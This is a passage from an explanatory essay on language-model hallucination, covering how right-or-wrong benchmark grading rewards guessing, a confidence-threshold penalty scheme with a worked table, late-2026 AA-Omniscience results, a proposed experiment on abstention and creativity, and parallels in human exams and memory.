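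The same reply applies to proofs that some questions are too hard for any computer. Even if a model cannot decrypt a message, "I don't know" is a valid answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

### Tests that reward guessing

If models can abstain, we still need to explain why they seldom do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Access to a search engine does not change the incentive, since guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

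They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

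| Chance of being right | Expected score for guessing, no penalty | Expected score for guessing, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero in both cases. With the penalty, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, even though it would have been right more often than not. Abstaining loses some correct answers, and how many depends on the threshold. But the guesses that right-or-wrong grading encourages below the threshold have nothing to do with novelty. If developers changed the grading, models could stop making these guesses without becoming less able to think of new things.

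### Error rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*).

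Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave no full answer to the other 10%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most 66%. By the same calculation, it was wrong on at most 12% of the questions and left at least 22% without a full answer. It had about as much knowledge as Fable 5.1, or somewhat less, but made far fewer false claims. The rate of false claims therefore depends on more than a model's knowledge, and even leading models differ considerably in how readily they abstain.

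Some of the progress since 2025 comes from greater knowledge. The highest accuracy was 57% earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 led. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

### Whether fewer falsehoods would mean fewer ideas

A test of factual knowledge cannot show whether a model that abstains more also produces fewer good ideas. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, provide slightly more relevant evidence. They deliberately miscalibrated models by shifting probability towards facts the models had learned well, which reduced hallucination, as one would expect from Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Such a model presumably also produces less about rare subjects, so this method could well reduce variety, whereas training a model to mark its guesses need not.

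In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one model, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. They would measure how often each copy made false claims, then ask all of them for scientific hypotheses, unusual uses for a brick and short stories. Judges who did not know which copy had produced an idea would rate its originality and usefulness. The copies should be allowed to label a hypothesis as a guess, because otherwise the test could not distinguish having an idea from asserting it.

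If the copies with fewer false claims also had fewer good ideas, that would support a trade-off for this kind of training. The strong reading requires the trade-off to hold for every kind of training, so a single method that reduced false claims without reducing good ideas would count against it.

There is some reason to expect the loss to be small. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which applies Kalai and Vempala's bound to scientific discovery, repeats their distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from underlying rules. The theorem's unavoidable errors concern arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, for which a guess is almost worthless. Useful new ideas mostly concern subjects with a pattern to extend, such as what related animals eat. A model that stopped guessing birthdays would lose very little, provided it could tell the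 two kinds of question apart. In practice many questions fall in between, and a model trained to be cautious about birthdays might become too cautious about what gorillas eat.

### The same causes in people

People also do not know most arbitrary facts, but they are under no pressure to state them as often as they appear in real text. Someone who has never heard of a woman does not usually volunteer what she had for lunch, so Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not directly apply to ordinary speech. The closest human case is a witness who never noticed a detail, such as the yield sign, and can either guess or admit to not having noticed it.

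Grading has a much clearer human counterpart. Students guess in multiple-choice exams and bluff in written ones for the reason Kalai and colleagues give, which is that a guess may earn marks when a blank answer would earn none. Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have discouraged this by deducting marks for wrong answers. Memory experiments that force a choice, such as the one with the red Datsun, create similar pressure to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where making up a fact such as someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

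Children face a similar conflict between breadth and accuracy when they learn to talk. A child who says "goed" has extended a pattern to a verb it doesn't fit, and other people's correct sentences give the child no direct evidence that "goed" is wrong. Something similar may happen with memories. Hardly anyone will correct a person who remembers a candle from the wrong restaurant dinner, so people get few negative examples from which to learn how far to trust such details. Developers can give a model more of this feedback, at least on subjects with good records, by checking its claims and training it on the results.
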